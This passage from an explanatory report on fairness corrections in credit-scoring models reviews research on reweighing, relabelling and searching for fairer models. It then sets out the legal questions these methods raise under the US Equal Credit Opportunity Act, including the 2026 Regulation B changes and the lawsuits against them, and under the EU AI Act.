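That result provides little evidence about women, however, because Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measured fairness only between age groups, even when the correction covered both age and sex. A method could have treated women, or young women in particular, worse without affecting the reported score. The dataset also includes only about 110 young women, and the researchers split it into three parts for training, choosing a cut-off and testing.

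With age alone as the protected attribute, accuracy ranged from 37% for the worst pair of methods to 70% for the best. Approving everyone would also be about 70% accurate, because 30% of the borrowers in the German Credit data are bad risks. The researchers chose cut-offs to balance accuracy between groups rather than to maximize overall accuracy, but these results still provide little evidence about how useful the methods would be for lending decisions.

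In 50 simulations, combining reweighing with a fairness penalty during training was usually more accurate than using either method alone, but in some runs it was much less accurate. A lender would have to test each combination on its own data.

### Finding a fairer model when outcomes are missing

Instead of asking how much accuracy a fairer model costs, a lender can ask how fair a model can be without losing much accuracy. Different models often have similar overall accuracy but treat individuals differently, so some may have smaller gaps between groups. Coston and colleagues developed a way to search for them that also allows for applicants with no repayment record:

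1. Measure the prediction error, or loss, of the lender's current model.
2. Choose how much extra loss is acceptable, such as 1%.
3. Among all models of a given type that stay within this limit, find the ones with the lowest and highest disparity.

The lower end of the range is

lowest disparity = min disparity(f), where loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(current model)

Here f is a candidate model and δ is the extra loss the lender accepts. The upper end uses the maximum instead. Disparity can be the difference between two groups' average predicted risk, or the same difference among people who would repay.

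Loss and disparity should cover all applicants, but the lender knows outcomes only for those who took loans. Coston and colleagues train a model on those borrowers to estimate each applicant's risk of default. One version of the method uses these estimates only for applicants without loans, while the other uses them for everyone, even in place of known outcomes. Both versions assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan.

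Coston and colleagues compared Compas, a tool that predicts reoffending, with simple models whose loss was within 1% of the tool's. Among these models, the difference in average predicted risk between Black and White defendants ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.19 for Compas. A model could therefore have a much smaller difference between the two groups without being noticeably less accurate.

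For credit, they looked only for the model with the smallest disparity. They used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from people new to the bank. About 45% of the applications led to loans, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. They measured disparity between applicants from socially disadvantaged regions and all other applicants.

The researchers did not know whether people without loans would have repaid, so they simulated approvals and defaults for the test. Their method reduced the disparity between regions and kept the AUC close to that of the benchmark models. It also produced lower disparities than reweighting borrowers to resemble all applicants. When the researchers tested only on people with loans, they underestimated the disparities and overestimated the AUC of models trained with reweighting or without accounting for missing outcomes.

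The simulated defaults rest on very little evidence, because Coston and colleagues learned the pattern of defaults from 20% of the applications, which would include only about 13 real defaults. The simulation also made approval depend only on recorded features, so outcomes were missing at random. If bank staff had used other information, the search might have selected a model whose real error was well above the limit.

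### Results change with the test split and the model

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, found that the results of fairness methods tend to change when researchers split the same data differently into training and test sets. How the data was prepared also affected the results. Results on small credit datasets are especially sensitive to the split, so a single split of German Credit is poor evidence for any method.

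Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann averaged many tests, which reduces the influence of chance. But a lender can't tell from an average across seven datasets whether a method will work on its own records. The effect of reweighing, for example, depends on how strongly weights affect the chosen model.

The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Defrance and colleagues ran larger tests on US census data, including one that predicted whether people had public health insurance. The yes-or-no decisions from a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group were almost 79% accurate, about the same as with no correction. But the method's scores had an AUC of about 70%, compared with 81% for the uncorrected model. This difference matters to a lender that uses scores to set interest rates as well as to approve loans.

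Those tests also show that comparing only two groups can hide large disparities. When Defrance and colleagues divided people into two groups, the uncorrected model's average score for each was within about 5% of the overall average. When they defined groups by combinations of several attributes, one group's average score differed from the overall average by 48%. The smallest remaining disparities were difficult to remove with methods that change the data. Learned fair representations could reduce the disparities between these groups, but the AUC fell to 63%.

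### What lenders use in practice

Reject inference is an established banking practice, but there is much less evidence that lenders correct their training data to make lending fairer. The Southern European lender and banks in Australia, Britain and the Benelux countries have provided data for the research, but the studies of those data are experiments on past records. None reports results from a lender using a corrected model to decide on new applications.

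According to Kozodoi and colleagues, replacing a model's training procedure can be expensive and may require a regulator's approval. Changing the model's outputs is easier because the lender can keep its existing model, and changing the training data falls somewhere in between. Ten of the 22 methods they catalogued handle only one protected attribute, although lenders have to consider several.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* warns that methods may behave differently in live lending, where applicants can adapt and a model's decisions affect its future training data. Lenders may also use corrections without publishing the results, so published research can't show how common the practice is.

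## May a lender use protected attributes to correct its training data?

Legal risk may be one reason lenders publish so little about correcting their data. Reweighing, massaging and most similar methods require the lender to have each past applicant's race, sex or other protected attribute when preparing the data, even if the finished model doesn't use it. US law restricts collecting this information and acting on it. EU law allows some use of it to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

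### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all kinds of credit in the United States. It forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Fair Housing Act separately bans discrimination in home loans.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, even without hostility. A lender that gives extra points to one racial group to make up for past refusals treats everyone else worse because of their race.

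Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group disproportionately without a good enough business reason. A minimum mortgage of $150,000, for example, might exclude many more Black than White applicants. A low disparate impact ratio can be evidence of disparate impact, but it doesn't prove a violation, because the lender can still try to justify the policy.

A lender whose model has a large gap between groups could be liable for disparate impact if it leaves the model alone, and for disparate treatment if it uses race to fix the gap.

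### When each method needs the applicant's group

| Method | When the lender needs to know the group | Risk of disparate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover, separate cut-offs | At every new decision | High, because the group changes the applicant's own result |
| Reweighing, massaging, preferential sampling | While preparing the data | Disputed |
| Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | While comparing models | Lower, but the group still influences which model the lender picks |
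| Reject inference, random test loans, better data on thin files | Never, except to check the results by group | Low |

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, makes the first row very hard to defend for race or sex. Its official commentary lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, as long as an elderly applicant's age doesn't count against them, but says, "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The disparate impact remover would give two people with the same income different repaired incomes because of their race.

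The exception for age matters when reading the research because many tests on credit data, including those by Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, used age, the protected attribute that US law gives lenders the most freedom to use. Even when using age, a lender has to check regularly that its system still predicts risk, which could be difficult if it trained the model on altered repayment labels.

### Estimating race when the lender can't ask

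US mortgage lenders must ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex. For most other consumer credit, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask. One exception is a self-test, in which a lender collects the information to check its own compliance. The regulation's commentary bars lenders from considering such information when they evaluate creditworthiness, so using it to calculate training weights would be risky.

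Lenders and regulators often estimate race instead. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname with information about where each group lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White. If 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans live in the applicant's area, the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 75%.

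Errors in these estimates weaken a correction. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants assigns 80% of each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to whether it approved the applicant. Approval rates would then appear to be 54% and 36% instead of 60% and 30%. Reweighing by estimated group would make the two estimated rates equal, so the data would look balanced to the lender, but the gap between the real groups would only fall from 30 points to about 20.

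Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The method tends to misclassify Black people in mostly White areas as White. If these applicants are approved more often than other Black applicants, the estimated gap could be too large instead of too small.

Using an estimate of race doesn't avoid the ban on disparate treatment, because a lender that treats someone differently because of their probable race is still acting on race.

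### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule published on April 22, 2026, removed disparate impact from the regulation. Under the old commentary, a neutral practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't meet as well by less disparate means. This gave lenders a reason to search for models with smaller gaps between groups. The new text states that ECOA does not provide for this "effects test". The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

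Under the new commentary, neutral criteria can be unlawful if they stand in for a protected attribute and the lender chose or used them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" members of particular groups. The word "advantaging" could cover a proxy that a lender uses to help a disfavoured group.

The rule made two other changes:

- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. Lenders may now direct encouraging statements at one group without this counting as discouraging others, so a lender could try to reduce selection bias by inviting more applications from a group missing from its data.
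- It barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programmes. These programmes had let lenders openly reserve credit for groups that would otherwise struggle to get it.

In June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026), the Bureau also withdrew its earlier guidance on these programmes.

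The CFPB's main reason for dropping disparate impact is the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders and others to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no such language about effects and that earlier regulators relied only on congressional reports. It adds that fear of liability could push lenders into racial balancing, which raises constitutional concerns, or deter them from trying new policies.

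Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. Some commenters pointed out that the Supreme Court had also accepted disparate-impact claims under a part of the Fair Housing Act that contains no language about effects. The Bureau replied that closely related provisions of that act supported the Court's reading, and that ECOA has no such provisions. Other commenters noted that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau thinks this wording could refer to degrees of intent.

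Opponents also warned that intent is especially hard to prove with automated credit models. This is a strong practical objection because a model trained on biased approvals can reproduce the bias without anyone at the lender intending it to, as Tenev's mortgage experiment showed.

Lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep using estimated race to check their compliance. The Bureau declined because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule therefore doesn't forbid these checks, but it doesn't confirm that they are allowed either.

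### Lawsuits and the response from the states

Courts don't have to accept the Bureau's reading. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts have assumed that ECOA allows them without deciding the question. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

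Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two non-profit groups and two companies filed the first in Washington, D.C. on May 27, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which does statistical analysis for banks and others, and the software firm SolasAI. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the Bureau acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also claim that the appointment of the Bureau's acting director was invalid, which would make the rule invalid too.

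The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them, sets out their case against all three changes. They argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in AI-based products, and that the Bureau has removed long-standing tools against it.

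If the plaintiffs win, lenders will again have a reason under Regulation B to reduce gaps they can't justify. But the ban on disparate treatment will still apply, so a victory wouldn't establish that lenders may reweight or relabel data by race.

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

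Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's legislature passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). Two weeks later, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

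New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This case is more relevant than the suits against the Bureau to a lender correcting its data, although a court could decide it without discussing training data.

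### Is correcting data by group itself discrimination?

No court appears to have decided whether a lender commits disparate treatment by reweighting or relabelling its training data by race or sex. There are serious arguments on both sides.

The case against these methods is that the lender counts a person's record differently because of their group. In the lending example, reweighing gives an approved member of the disfavoured group a weight of 1.5 and an approved member of the favoured group a weight of 0.75. The purpose is to change who gets loans in future. A critic could describe the finished model as a set of neutral criteria designed to give one group an advantage, which is close to what the new commentary prohibits.

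The case in favour is that if the finished model doesn't use race as an input, two applicants with the same features get the same score whatever their race. The weights affect only how the lender builds a rule that applies to everyone. If past loan officers refused people because of their race, a correction also removes the effect of racial treatment from the model rather than adding to it.

The closest Supreme Court precedent, Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), supports arguments on both sides. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this violated employment law, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it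 so that everyone has a fair chance.

Training a model resembles designing a test, since the lender hasn't yet scored anyone with the model. Massaging looks more like New Haven's decision, because it overrides recorded results to improve the racial balance. But the relabelled people are past applicants, and relabelling doesn't take a loan away from them.

Some commenters on the Bureau's rule argued that credit isn't a competition for a fixed number of places, so helping one group need not hurt another. That argument doesn't fit standard reweighing or massaging, which keep the overall approval rate in the data fixed, so one group's rate can rise only if the other's falls. It would better fit a method that only relabels wrongly refused applicants as approved.

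A lender probably has a stronger legal position if it can show that particular decisions were discriminatory. Suppose an internal review finds that one officer refused 40 applicants who met every written requirement, and emails show that race was the reason. The lender then has evidence about those decisions to support correcting the 40 labels, which it would not have if it switched 75 labels in each group only because that number would equalise approval rates.

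### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Scoring companies for business loans and detecting financial fraud don't fall under this heading.

The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The developer must also identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance.

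These duties cover both label bias and selection bias. The Act also singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, such as a credit model that a lender retrains on its own approvals. But it doesn't prescribe a method or define how representative the data must be.

EU data protection law gives special protection to some information, including racial or ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not specially protected, so a lender can use them to check or correct its data under the ordinary rules. Estimating ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, as the study of the Southern European lender did, probably counts as processing specially protected information, because the EU's Court of Justice has applied the special rules to inferred facts.

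As adopted in 2024, the AI Act permits developers of high-risk systems to process this specially protected information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The developer limits reuse of the information and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality.
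- The developer doesn't share the information with other parties.
- It deletes the information once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the information and why other data would not do.

The deletion rule is hard to apply to reweighing because the weights can reveal group membership. In the lending example, a weight of 1.5 shows that an approved applicant belongs to the disfavoured group. To remove the information completely, the lender would have to delete the individual weights as well as the original column. It would then need to collect the information again before calculating new weights for the same people.

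A correction can be unlawful even if the lender is allowed to process the protected attributes it uses. EU law separately bans racial and sex discrimination in access to services, but it lets member states adopt positive action measures to make up for disadvantages. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether a reweighted credit model would count as prohibited discrimination or permitted positive action.

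An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk credit scoring from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.
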